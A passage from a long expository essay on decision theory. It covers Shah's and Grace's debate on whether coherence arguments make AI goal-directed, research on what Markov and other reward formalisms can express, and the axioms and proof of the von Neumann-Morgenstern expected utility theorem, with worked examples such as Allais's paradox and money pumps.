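| bus | bus | walk | 1 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2 |
| bus | bus | bus | 1.7 |
| bus | walk | walk | 1.3 |
| bus | walk | bus | 1 |
| walk | bus | walk | 1 |
| walk | bus | bus | 0.7 |
| walk | walk | walk | 0.3 |
| walk | walk | bus | 0 |

The perverse table ranks first and the most sensible one ranks last. The same method would work for any of the other seven tables, or for any of the 16,384 tables in the three-morning example.

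The method requires every row to have some chance of being reached. If rain on Tuesday were impossible, for example, the top two tables would tie. If acts can affect how long the agent keeps going, the chosen table might end the process early, and another table might then collect more points by departing from it once and carrying on. The formula therefore needs a precaution in such cases, such as giving no points after the first departure.

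The method is useless for instructing a genie, because the author has to copy out the whole table before writing the formula, which leaves the genie nothing to choose. But it shows that we learn nothing about a table from knowing only that it is best under some formula.

### Whether all behaviour pursues a goal

Shah was responding to a common argument about AI. According to "coherence arguments", if an agent departs from expected utility theory, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and sometimes does better. A very intelligent agent would presumably avoid such mistakes, so it should look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people conclude that it will also pursue goals in a dangerous way.

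Shah rejected the last step. He imagined a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table filled in at random. Each maximises a formula of the *U*(*h*, *a*) kind, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything.

He made an exception for an agent that maximises an explicitly written utility function. He expected such an agent to usually behave as if it had a goal, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple. Fallenstein's genie falls under this exception, since it evaluates a formula that somebody has written.

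A commenter made the related point that a policy that reacts to every history in an effectively random way needs a full lookup table, which would be too large to build. Shah agreed with the broader point, but replied that one can still build a robot that twitches at random just by connecting a random number generator to its motors.

The genie can store tables of any size, but the formula's author has limited time to write. For given beliefs about the world, a formula can rank at most one table above all the others. A million one-byte characters can form 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts, while the agent with ten bytes of input and two actions has about 2 to the power of 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible tables. Formulas of a million characters can therefore single out almost none of those tables. A short formula doesn't necessarily express a sensible goal, however. One example is "one point for every action that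 starts with A".

In a 2019 reply, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but proposed a different test: a system seems goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. One could predict the twitching robot with a program that models the entire world and picks whatever best satisfies a utility function built around twitching, but a program that just prints "twitch" repeatedly would be shorter and no less accurate. Treating a chess program as if it wanted to win, however, makes it much easier to predict. Shah thought the test captured something about how people use the word "goal", but objected that its result depends on what the observer knows. He noted that many of his relatives find it easiest to think of their laptops as pursuing goals, which gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world.

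In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argued that Shah had shown only that coherence does not make any behaviour impossible. She argued that coherence could still make some behaviour more likely, because whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants as well as what it does. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so it ends up paying $6 a week for less than it had for $5.

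If the program wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these two aims differently each time, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change it. This holds even though an observer could always suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. Grace expected such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one peculiar sequence of trades.

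Grace did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. It doesn't apply to the genie, whose formula already specifies how to trade one outcome against another. In Fallenstein's story, the pressure applies to the human who writes the formula.

In the comments, a critic pointed out that Shah's construction works less well if we know everything a system would do in other circumstances. Shah conceded that calling the system an expected utility maximiser would then no longer be empty. For example, if the commuter's choices between pairs of tables went in a circle, no formula could rank the tables to match. Shah thought his main conclusion still held, because people who argue from an AI's intelligence alone don't have such detailed knowledge of it.

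The dispute continued in 2026, when a commenter argued that Shah's objection had missed the point. Most training environments grade an AI on later results. An AI that wasted resources by trading in circles would get poor grades, even if it fundamentally wanted to trade in circles, so training would remove it. Another commenter replied that one has to explain why the AI cares about results at all before concluding that a very capable AI will pursue them in worrying ways. Training may well explain why it cares, but the coherence theorems do not.

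The two sides seem closer than the titles of their posts suggest. Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he claims that this is a fact about people and their methods, and that nobody can prove it from the mathematics of expected utility.

### What the demand for outcomes rules out

Fallenstein writes for people who already want to steer the future, so the argument doesn't have to explain why an agent would care about results. It also requires the formula to depend only on outcomes. By itself, this requirement excludes very little and allows formulas like Shah's, because an outcome can include the agent's own acts, such as "the commuter took the bus on a dry Monday". Naming the commuter also satisfies the ban on referring to "this agent".

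The requirement is more restrictive when the agent ignores some features of the outcome. Suppose the commuter cares only about arriving dry or wet. Either act leaves the commuter dry on a dry day, so two tables that differ only in what they prescribe for dry days must tie. No formula about being dry or wet can therefore single out the perverse table. A formula that favours getting wet would rank it first, but tied with three others. A paperclip maximiser's formula ignores almost everything, so it produces many ties.

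Shah made a similar observation about expected utility theory. The theory is not very informative if outcomes are complete histories of the universe. It can be more informative if they are snapshots of the world at one time, but snapshots can't capture everything people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

Readers of Shah's post also discussed a theorem that shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a very patient agent is given a reward drawn at random, independently for each state of the world. For most such rewards, the best policy steers towards parts of the future that leave more final states available. Some rewards make twitching the best policy, but they are unusual. The theorem's author acknowledged that the rewards people give to real systems don't come from such a random draw.

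Even a formula that scores complete histories can't express every wish. Suppose the commuter wants to do the same thing on Tuesday whatever the weather, and doesn't mind whether that means walking or taking the bus. There are four plans for Tuesday, and the formula would have to score the two constant ones above the two that depend on the weather. Since only one kind of weather will occur, each plan's score is 0.7 times the value of its act on a dry day plus 0.3 times the value of its act on a wet one. The scores of the two constant plans therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so the constant plans can't both score higher than both of the others.

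The formula can make either "always walk" or "always take the bus" the single best plan, but it can't express indifference between them. A record of what happened on Tuesday doesn't show what the commuter would have done in different weather. As with Alice's chance to recommend Bob, the outcome would have to include facts about what would have happened.

### Rewards that depend only on the present

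In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer usually chooses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent's score is the expected value of Σ *γᵗR*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁), where *R* is the reward and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. According to the reward hypothesis, maximising a sum of this kind can represent everything we mean by goals and purposes.

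Whether a reward can single out the commuter's muddy-path rule depends on what the state includes. If the state is just today's weather, the reward can't distinguish one dry morning from another, so it can't single out the rule. The designer can fix this by adding whether the path is muddy to the state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey with Markov rewards when the states are already fixed. They considered three kinds of task:

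- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them uncompared
- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and acts of a given length.

They proved that for each kind, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their main example has two states and two acts, and the acceptable policies are the ones that choose each act in exactly one state. For the commuter, this means walking on exactly one of two days. For "walk, then bus" to be better than walking twice, Tuesday's reward must be higher for the bus than for walking. For "bus, then walk" to be better than taking the bus twice, Tuesday's reward must be higher for walking. These conditions can't both hold, and changing *γ* doesn't help. The designer would need a reward for Tuesday that depends on what the commuter did on Monday.

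*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact rule for when a set of policies can be the complete set of best ones. Each state must have a list of permitted acts, and the set must contain exactly the policies that keep to those lists. The designer can then give 0 for a permitted act and −1 for any other. For example, if someone can walk or take the bus on each of two days, there are four plans and 15 non-empty sets of plans. Each day's list can be "walk", "bus" or "either", so only 3 × 3 = 9 of those sets follow the rule.

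By the same rule, no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction" for an agent on a grid, because a policy that mixes directions would score just as well. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because playing rock every time would be optimal too.

The designer can express some additional goals by allowing the acceptable policies to have different scores, as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. For example, "walk at least once" has three acceptable plans, and they can't all tie for best unless taking the bus twice ties with them. But a reward of one point per walk scores all three above taking the bus twice. Allowing different scores doesn't help with "walk exactly once", because the argument about Tuesday's rewards doesn't depend on the acceptable plans tying.

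Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to tell whether a suitable reward exists. For each policy, they calculate how often it is expected to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's score is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard method, can solve all of these inequalities together. It finds the rewards that give the largest margin between policies that should differ. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward can express the task.

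The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description, though a full ranking of policies can itself be enormous. The method also requires that rewards can be any number. If the designer can use only 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases.

Abel and colleagues then drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three acts. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. These trends may not hold in larger environments, but they suggest the failures go beyond a few contrived examples.

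One of the theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward. Fallenstein's author, who can't survey the tables before writing to the genie, is in a similar position.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues looked for conditions on preferences under which a Markov reward must exist, rather than for tasks that rewards can't express. They added to von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and let the discount *γ* vary with what has just happened. They defined preferring one policy to another as preferring, from some time onwards, the distribution of outcomes that the first one produces. This seems to exclude one of Abel and colleagues' simpler counterexamples,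 in which the designer wants to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues also noted that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that use the same states as the environment, which fits the example of the mud.

Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of policies that don't involve chance, some collection of Markov rewards can pick out that set. A policy is acceptable if its total for each reward reaches a minimum. For example, the commuter could earn one kind of point for walking and another for taking the bus, and need at least one of each. This expresses "walk exactly once" over two days, but it doesn't determine which of the acceptable plans a genie should choose.

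### Between the two extremes

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing down an objective. One way counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper settles whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Four of the 17 can be put in order, so that each row can express everything the rows above it can.

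| What the formula scores | Example of a wish it can express |
|---|---|
| Each step, by the current state, act and next state (Markov reward) | Walk whenever it is dry |
| Each step, with a limited memory of earlier ones (a "reward machine") | Walk on exactly one of two days |
| Each complete history, averaged by probability | Never miss a day, for ever |
| The whole distribution of probabilities over histories | Make arriving dry at least 50% likely, and ignore any improvement beyond that |

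A reward machine can't express "never miss a day, for ever" because small changes in a policy make only small changes to the policy's score, and this objective needs the score to jump from 0 to 1 between two policies that are almost the same. If the commuter has a 0.1% chance of missing any given day, a miss is certain eventually and the policy must score 0, but if the chance is zero, it must score 1.

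A formula that averages the values of histories cannot express the 50% threshold. If arriving dry has a higher value than arriving wet, raising its probability from 50% to 90% improves the score. If the values are equal, a 10% chance scores as well as a 50% chance. Expected utility over histories is on the third row, so Fallenstein's theory rules this wish out. Subramani and colleagues left open whether this means the theory is too strict or the wish is unreasonable.

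Two methods can express more than the last row, and neither covers everything the other can. One assigns a number to the policy itself, which allows a preference about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. The other ranks the distributions directly, without numbers. This allows someone to put safety first and consider cost only to break exact ties, a ranking that in general no single number can represent. A direct ranking of all the policies is the most expressive option, since by definition it can capture any preference among them.

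Linear temporal logic, long-run average reward and reward machines can't be ranked by how much they can express, because for any two of them, each can express something the other can't. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always" and "eventually", can express the wish never to miss a day. But its formulas are only true or false of each history, so they can't put three policies in strict order in a world without chance. An objective based on long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only in the early days, however terrible.

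Subramani and colleagues concluded that no method is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They only suspected that the most expressive methods are intractable, and left the trade-off to future work. One sign of the difficulty is that their construction for matching the last row of the table by combining ordinary rewards uses one reward for every combination of state, act and next state. A small grid with 11 squares and 4 moves would need 11 × 4 × 11 = 484 rewards. They also studied only policies that respond to the current state, whereas Fallenstein's tables can respond to the whole past. Many but not all of their results carry over to such policies.

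A genie would remove the difficulty of optimising, so its owner could use the most expressive method available, but would still have to write the formula. A formula that can count walks over a complete history can express "walk exactly once in three mornings" in one line, while a direct ranking of the commuter's tables needs 16,384 entries to express the same goal.

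## From a ranking to expected utility

A formula can rank every table consistently without using expected utility, for example by the worst outcome each table could lead to, or by the most likely one. *Why you must maximize expected utility* adds premises that rule out such formulas. Only the probabilities of outcomes may matter, the agent must be able to rank any two sets of probabilities, and the ranking must satisfy two conditions called Independence and Continuity. Fallenstein thinks that steering the world in a consistent direction requires all of these except Continuity, which the post adopts mainly for convenience.

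### Only the probabilities of outcomes matter

For each table, the genie calculates how likely every outcome is. Decision theorists call a list of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. The premise is that if tables *a* and *b* lead to the same lottery, so that *P*(*o* | *a*) = *P*(*o* | *b*) for every outcome *o*, the agent must be indifferent between them.

Fallenstein warns that this is "not at all a mild assumption", although most accounts build it into their definitions instead of listing it as an axiom. The argument for it is that an outcome already contains everything the agent cares about, and a Bayesian uses probability to measure how likely each outcome is, so nothing is left that could make one table better than another with the same lottery.

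Many people's choices conflict with this. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

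Fallenstein addresses readers who are already Bayesians, and a Bayesian who thinks black and red are equally likely has to be indifferent between the two bets. Someone who minds betting at unknown odds can still express that preference, but has to make the odds part of the outcome, for example "won a bet at known odds". Anyone who thinks that unknown odds call for something other than a probability rejects the argument's starting assumption.

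### Ranking every pair of lotteries

The sign ≽ again means "at least as good as", but now it compares lotteries. The ranking must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for all *P* and *Q*, either *P* ≽ *Q* or *Q* ≽ *P*, or both.
- Transitivity: for all *P*, *Q* and *R*, if *P* ≽ *Q* and *Q* ≽ *R*, then *P* ≽ *R*.

If both *P* ≽ *Q* and *Q* ≽ *P* hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written *P* ~ *Q*. If only *P* ≽ *Q* holds, the agent strictly prefers *P*, written *P* ≻ *Q*.

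The best-known defence of these conditions is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has the example of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. A corrupt dean first offers A, then charges $20 to replace it with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A. The academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

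An academic who knew the dean's plan would stop after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim know every offer in advance, and rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The academic holds A, and the dean first asks for $20 to make no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses that too, C. The academic works backwards from the last offer, where they would choose C over A. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, so the academic would accept B. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore means ending up with B, and the academic would rather have A minus $20. So the academic pays, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

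The calculation relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. He thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but only "almost" a money-pump argument for Continuity.

Fallenstein was impressed by money-pump arguments but not fully persuaded, because perhaps an agent could break the rules only when nobody was in a position to take advantage. A commenter under the post made a related point about people, who would lose a great deal of money if their preferences really went in circles, yet anyone who tried to collect it "would not get very far". Fallenstein instead considers someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and has several plans with different chances of saving different numbers. It seems doubtful that which plan is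 better at 12:01 could depend on whether there was an opportunity to choose at 11:59. This reason would hold even if nobody were trying to exploit the agent.

### Preferences with gaps

Having to choose doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because someone may choose without having ranked the options. Take Sen's example of a person who can't rank two careers, and suppose they are law and music. If the person were indifferent between them, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make them prefer law. If it doesn't, the person has a gap in their preferences, and neither career is at least as good as the other.

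Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, showed that it is one of three similar arguments and worked out exactly which conditions of rationality each needs to reveal a gap. They concluded that the arguments need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the preferences are complete. The career example suggests why. If the person is indifferent between law and music, and also between music and law with $100 more, then transitivity implies that they are indifferent to the extra $100, yet they want it. If there is a gap, there is no contradiction, and they can choose either career.

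The gap does allow a different money pump. Suppose the person has an offer in law and can exchange it for one in music, then later exchange music for the same law job with $100 less. They have no preference against either exchange, so they may accept both and end up with a worse job than the one they had. But their preferences don't require them to make both exchanges, and they can protect themselves by never accepting an option strictly worse than one they have turned down. Under this rule, once they leave law for music, they stay in music. If their strict preferences are transitive and they know what is coming, they can follow the rule without acting against a preference, because they would not have given up the first job if everything they could reach afterwards was worse.

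This matters for the coherence arguments that Shah discussed. Their first step is that departing from expected utility theory means following an inferior strategy, and writers on AI risk have often said that "coherence theorems" prove this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't prove it, because its statement contains nothing about exploitation or wasted resources. Savage's theorem doesn't prove it either. The "complete class theorem" concerns strategies that are worse than an alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments concern exploitation, but they need assumptions about how agents choose over time, and the protective rule breaks one of those assumptions.

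Some defenders of coherence arguments see this as a dispute about a name. They think the theorems obviously bear on whether an agent is coherent, just as Arrow's theorem bears on voting even where its assumptions fail. A more substantial reply appeals to Decision-Tree Separability. Once the person is in music, the old law job is no longer available, and it is hard to see why it should count against a new one. If it shouldn't, the protective rule is irrational. This seems reasonable as a claim about what an ideally rational agent ought to do, but it is less convincing as a prediction about machines, since an engineer can easily give a machine a memory and a rule that uses it.

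Others reply that an agent that follows the rule will come to look as if its preferences were complete. After it has exchanged law for music, it treats music as better than law minus $100, and an observer might say it had valued the two jobs equally all along. This reply may often be true in practice, but the agent's apparent ranking depends on the order in which the offers arrived, so two copies of it could end up with different rankings.

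Gaps weaken the case for Transitivity too. Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money pump for Transitivity fails if rational preferences can have gaps. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. The pump requires them to exchange A for C, then pay to move up to B and pay again to return to A, but they have no reason to make the first exchange because they don't prefer C to A.

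Exploitation isn't a concern for Fallenstein's genie, because it picks a table only once. Even a formula with gaps could tell it to avoid any table that is strictly worse than another available one. Several tables might remain, and the genie could pick among them at random without wasting anything. Completeness also requires the formula to compare those remaining tables. Fallenstein requires Completeness because a direction without it seems unfinished, which is a weaker reason than the threat of losing money for nothing. Filling the gaps also takes effort, and an author who fills them hurriedly, one at a time, may create cycles that a dean could exploit. Giving each lottery a number prevents cycles, but some of the numbers will be arbitrary.

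### Omega's coin and the Independence axiom

Fallenstein introduces Independence with a bet. Omega, a powerful being, will toss a fair coin and asks for a bet by post. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game and probably send a book worth $55 to $70 as consolation.

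Suppose the agent prefers heads if the game is certain to go ahead. Completeness and Transitivity do not determine what it should do when there is a chance of cancellation, because the lotteries that include the book are different from the ones without it. Yet it seems obvious that the agent should still bet on heads. Heads is better if Omega is at home, the bet makes no difference if Omega is away, and the bet can't affect whether Omega is away.

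To state the general rule, we need mixtures of lotteries. The mixture α*P* + (1 − α)*R* gives a chance α of playing lottery *P* and otherwise plays *R*. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with three outcomes. If *P* has probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and *R* has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), a mixture with α = 0.6 has the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first of these is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2. Independence then requires, for all lotteries *P*, *Q* and *R* and every α above 0 and below 1:

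*P* ≽ *Q* if and only if α*P* + (1 − α)*R* ≽ α*Q* + (1 − α)*R*.

In words, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. In Omega's game, *P* is the bet on heads, *Q* is the bet on tails, *R* is the book, and α is 0.97.

Li divides the axiom into a part about strict preference and a part about indifference. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, also by Gustafsson, uses only the part about strict preference, which is enough when the other axioms hold.

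Independence excludes some rankings that meet every earlier requirement. For example, suppose the commuter wants at least a 50% chance of arriving dry and doesn't care about any improvement beyond that. A 100% chance and a 50% chance then tie. But if the commuter mixes each equally with a certainty of arriving wet, the chances of arriving dry fall to 50% and 25%, and the first is strictly better.

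Fallenstein also defends the axiom by comparing it with a rule about evidence. Suppose someone tests whether a woman is a witch. If one result would make them more confident that she is, and the other would leave their confidence unchanged, they should already be more confident than they are. Likewise, if one piece of news would make an option more attractive to someone, and the opposite news would make it no less attractive, they should already find it more attractive than they do.

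The comparison makes Independence easier to grasp but doesn't quite prove it. The rule about evidence follows from arithmetic, because today's probability is the average of the probabilities one expects to have after the test. To apply the rule to attractiveness, we have to assume that a gamble's attractiveness also depends on the attractiveness of its parts taken separately, which is close to what critics of Independence deny.

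### Why people break Independence

The most famous objection comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who offered people two choices in the early 1950s. The sums here are in millions.

| | Chance of 1 million | Chance of 5 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100% | – | – |
| Option B | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Option C | 11% | – | 89% |
| Option D | – | 10% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C, but no expected utility function is consistent with both choices. If *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ are the utilities of the three prizes, choosing A over B means that 0.11*u*₁ is greater than 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀, while choosing D over C means that 0.11*u*₁ is smaller. Replacing an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, and under Independence this change should not affect the choice.

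Defenders of the axiom reply that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million, so "nothing" in B is a different outcome from "nothing" in D. This is a fair point, but we could test whether it explains the choices by sending the money to a charity and never telling the chooser which prize it received. Anyone who still chose A and D would not be avoiding disappointment. They might value certainty itself, which Independence does not allow. If defenders can also distinguish the outcomes in the charity case, no choices will ever count as breaking the axiom, so *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a limit, much like Broome's, on when outcomes count as different.

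Someone who makes Allais's choices may also be exploitable. Suppose 89 of 100 tickets win nothing, and the other 11 give either a certain million or a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Before the draw, choosing between these two prizes is the same as choosing between C and D, and the person prefers the gamble. If they then learn that they hold one of the 11 tickets, they may prefer the certain million. An exploiter could charge them before the draw to select the gamble and again afterwards to cancel it.

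They can avoid the second payment by keeping to their plan. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that agents must satisfy Independence if they always carry out their plans and judge each choice only by what is still possible. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended agents who carry out their plans but reject the rule of judging each choice only by what is still possible. A genie that selects a complete table never has a chance to pay twice, so the case for it to satisfy Independence has to rest on the reasoning about Omega rather than on a money pump.

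Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, has prompted a more recent challenge to Independence. In one repeated bet, a person's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The average result of a round is a 5% gain, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Nearly everyone who keeps playing will eventually lose almost everything, while a tiny number become so rich that the average still rises. A sensible player looks at the whole series and refuses. This refusal is consistent with Independence, because the player maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is an expected utility. Some people infer that the player breaks Independence by not judging gambles branch by branch. The player's choices in single rounds do depend on how winnings build up, but the ranking of lotteries over final wealth stays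 the same. The example is still a good reason not to maximise expected money.

### The parent, the car and the coin

Fallenstein considers another common objection to Independence. A parent with one old car and two children is indifferent between giving it to the younger child (*P*) and to the older one (*Q*), but strictly prefers to toss a coin. This preference violates Independence. Since *P* ~ *Q*, mixing each equally with *Q* must give another tie, so ½*P* + ½*Q* ~ ½*Q* + ½*Q*. The right-hand side is *Q*, so the coin toss can be no better than giving the car to the older child.

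The objection goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 that a society might care about giving two people a fair chance even if it didn't mind which of them benefited. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina turned it into a story about a mother who can give a treat to only one of her children, Abigail or Benjamin. She tosses a coin and Benjamin loses. He reminds her that she preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss, but she tells him that he has had his chance.

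Fallenstein replies by supposing that the parent, instead of tossing a coin, asks the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, and thinks either answer equally likely. Each child still has a 50% chance of getting the car. Anyone who prefers the coin to the teacher should therefore object to the premise that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, which comes before Independence in the argument.

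The parent should therefore include the method of choosing in each outcome. "The younger child got the car after a coin toss" may be better than "I decided that the younger child would get it", and both may be better than "the teacher picked the younger child". With these outcomes, preferring the coin breaks no axiom. Machina's mother isn't inconsistent either. Once she has tossed the coin, giving Abigail the treat completes a fair procedure, and a second toss would spoil it.

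Fallenstein adds that nobody can steer towards "each child had a 50% chance", because it is not a property of the world. "The parent assigned each child a 50% chance" is such a property, but the teacher example shows that it is probably not quite the one the parent wants. A commenter suggested that what matters is how the choice looks to the children. Someone who can take only one of two shells, and has no preference between them, has no reason to toss a coin, whereas the parent tosses one to show the children that neither is the favourite.

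The reply seems right about what the parent cares about, but it requires the parent to rank lotteries that nobody could arrange. Independence applies to every lottery over the outcomes, including one in which the younger child is certain to get the car by winning a fair toss. That lottery is impossible, because a coin that is certain to favour the younger child isn't fair. Fallenstein justifies requiring the axiom for all lotteries by saying that the author can't rule out that the genie might face any particular one of them, but the author can rule out lotteries like this one.

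### Continuity and the theorem

The remaining axiom concerns extreme outcomes. Continuity requires that if *P* ≻ *Q*, then for every lottery *R* there is some probability ε above 0 such that

(1 − ε)*P* + ε*R* ≻ *Q* and *P* ≻ (1 − ε)*Q* + ε*R*.

In other words, the agent would accept a small enough risk of any terrible outcome to get something better, and it would not take a real loss for a wonderful outcome if the chance of getting it were small enough.

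Continuity implies that someone who prefers $50 to $40 would accept a small enough chance of dying today to get the $50 instead. Critics have treated this as absurd, but most people already satisfy Continuity in everyday life. Fallenstein points out that they accept such a deal whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10, or decide that a sneeze isn't worth the price of a doctor.

With all the premises in place, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem follows. If there are finitely many outcomes and a ranking of lotteries satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, then there is a utility function *u* such that

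*P* ≽ *Q* if and only if Σ *P*(*o*)*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *Q*(*o*)*u*(*o*),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. The converse also holds, so the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, as Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, confirmed with the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Li did similar work with a proof assistant called Lean. These checks leave no serious doubt about the derivation, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

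An example with three of Omega's prizes shows how the proof works. The best prize, $10,000, is given a utility of 1, and the worst, $1, a utility of 0. The utility of $100 is then the chance of getting $10,000, with $1 otherwise, that the agent considers exactly as good as a certain $100. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 2%, the utility of $100 is 0.02.

Now compare two lotteries:

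| | $10,000 | $100 | $1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Lottery Y | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.062 |

Independence allows us to replace the $100 in Y with the gamble that the agent finds equally good. Y then becomes a 6.2% chance of $10,000 with $1 otherwise, and X is a 10% chance of $10,000 with $1 otherwise. The agent prefers X because it gives a larger chance of the better prize. The expected utility of any lottery is the chance of the best prize in the gamble between the best and worst prizes that the agent finds equally good.

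The same figures determine which side of Omega's bet is better. If the book has utility *b*, betting on heads is worth 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03*b*, and betting on tails is worth 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.03*b*. Heads is better by 0.4753, whatever the value of *b*.

A commenter compared the argument to using Arrow's theorem to justify a dictatorship. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions unless one voter decides everything, and most people respond by giving up a condition. The comparison is logically fair, because someone who finds expected utility unacceptable can treat the expected utility theorem as a reason to give up one of its premises. Completeness looks like the easiest to give up. Another commenter noted that most people don't maximise any expected utility, since their choices between the same lotteries change when someone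 describes the results as losses instead of gains.

### What the numbers mean

Other numbers would work as well as 1, 0.02 and 0. Multiplying every utility by 50 and adding 10 gives 60, 11 and 10. Lottery X then scores 15 and lottery Y scores 13.1, so X still ranks higher. In general, two utility functions *u* and *v* represent the same ranking exactly when *v*(*o*) = *a* × *u*(*o*) + *b* for every outcome *o*, with *a* above 0. This is called a positive affine transformation.

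Adding a constant can turn any negative utility into a positive one, so zero has no special status and a negative utility doesn't mark an outcome as bad. Only ratios of differences in utility are fixed. The difference in utility between $100 and $10,000 is 49 times the difference between $1 and $100 on both scales.

Squaring the utilities, by contrast, gives 1, 0.0004 and 0, which keeps the prizes in order but changes the ranking of lotteries. A certain $100 is better than a 1% chance of $10,000 with $1 otherwise under the original utilities, but worse after squaring.

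The 0.02 therefore reflects a trade-off between risks that the agent accepts, not how much good $100 would do. An agent might feel that $100 was a tenth as good as $10,000 but still refuse to give up a 3% chance of $10,000 for it. Fallenstein thinks that someone who feels that two improvements are about equally large needs a very good reason to give them very different utilities, but the decision is still the agent's. An author can't write down how valuable each outcome seems and expect decision theory to convert these values into attitudes to risk. To assign a number to any outcome, the author has to decide which gambles the genie should take on their behalf.

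### Preferences without Continuity

Some people might want to save lives, but not if doing so carried any probability, however small, of infinitely many people suffering for ever. This preference violates Continuity. Fallenstein sees no good argument that it is incoherent, and shows in *Math appendix for “Why you must maximize expected utility”* that people who hold it still have a utility function of a kind.

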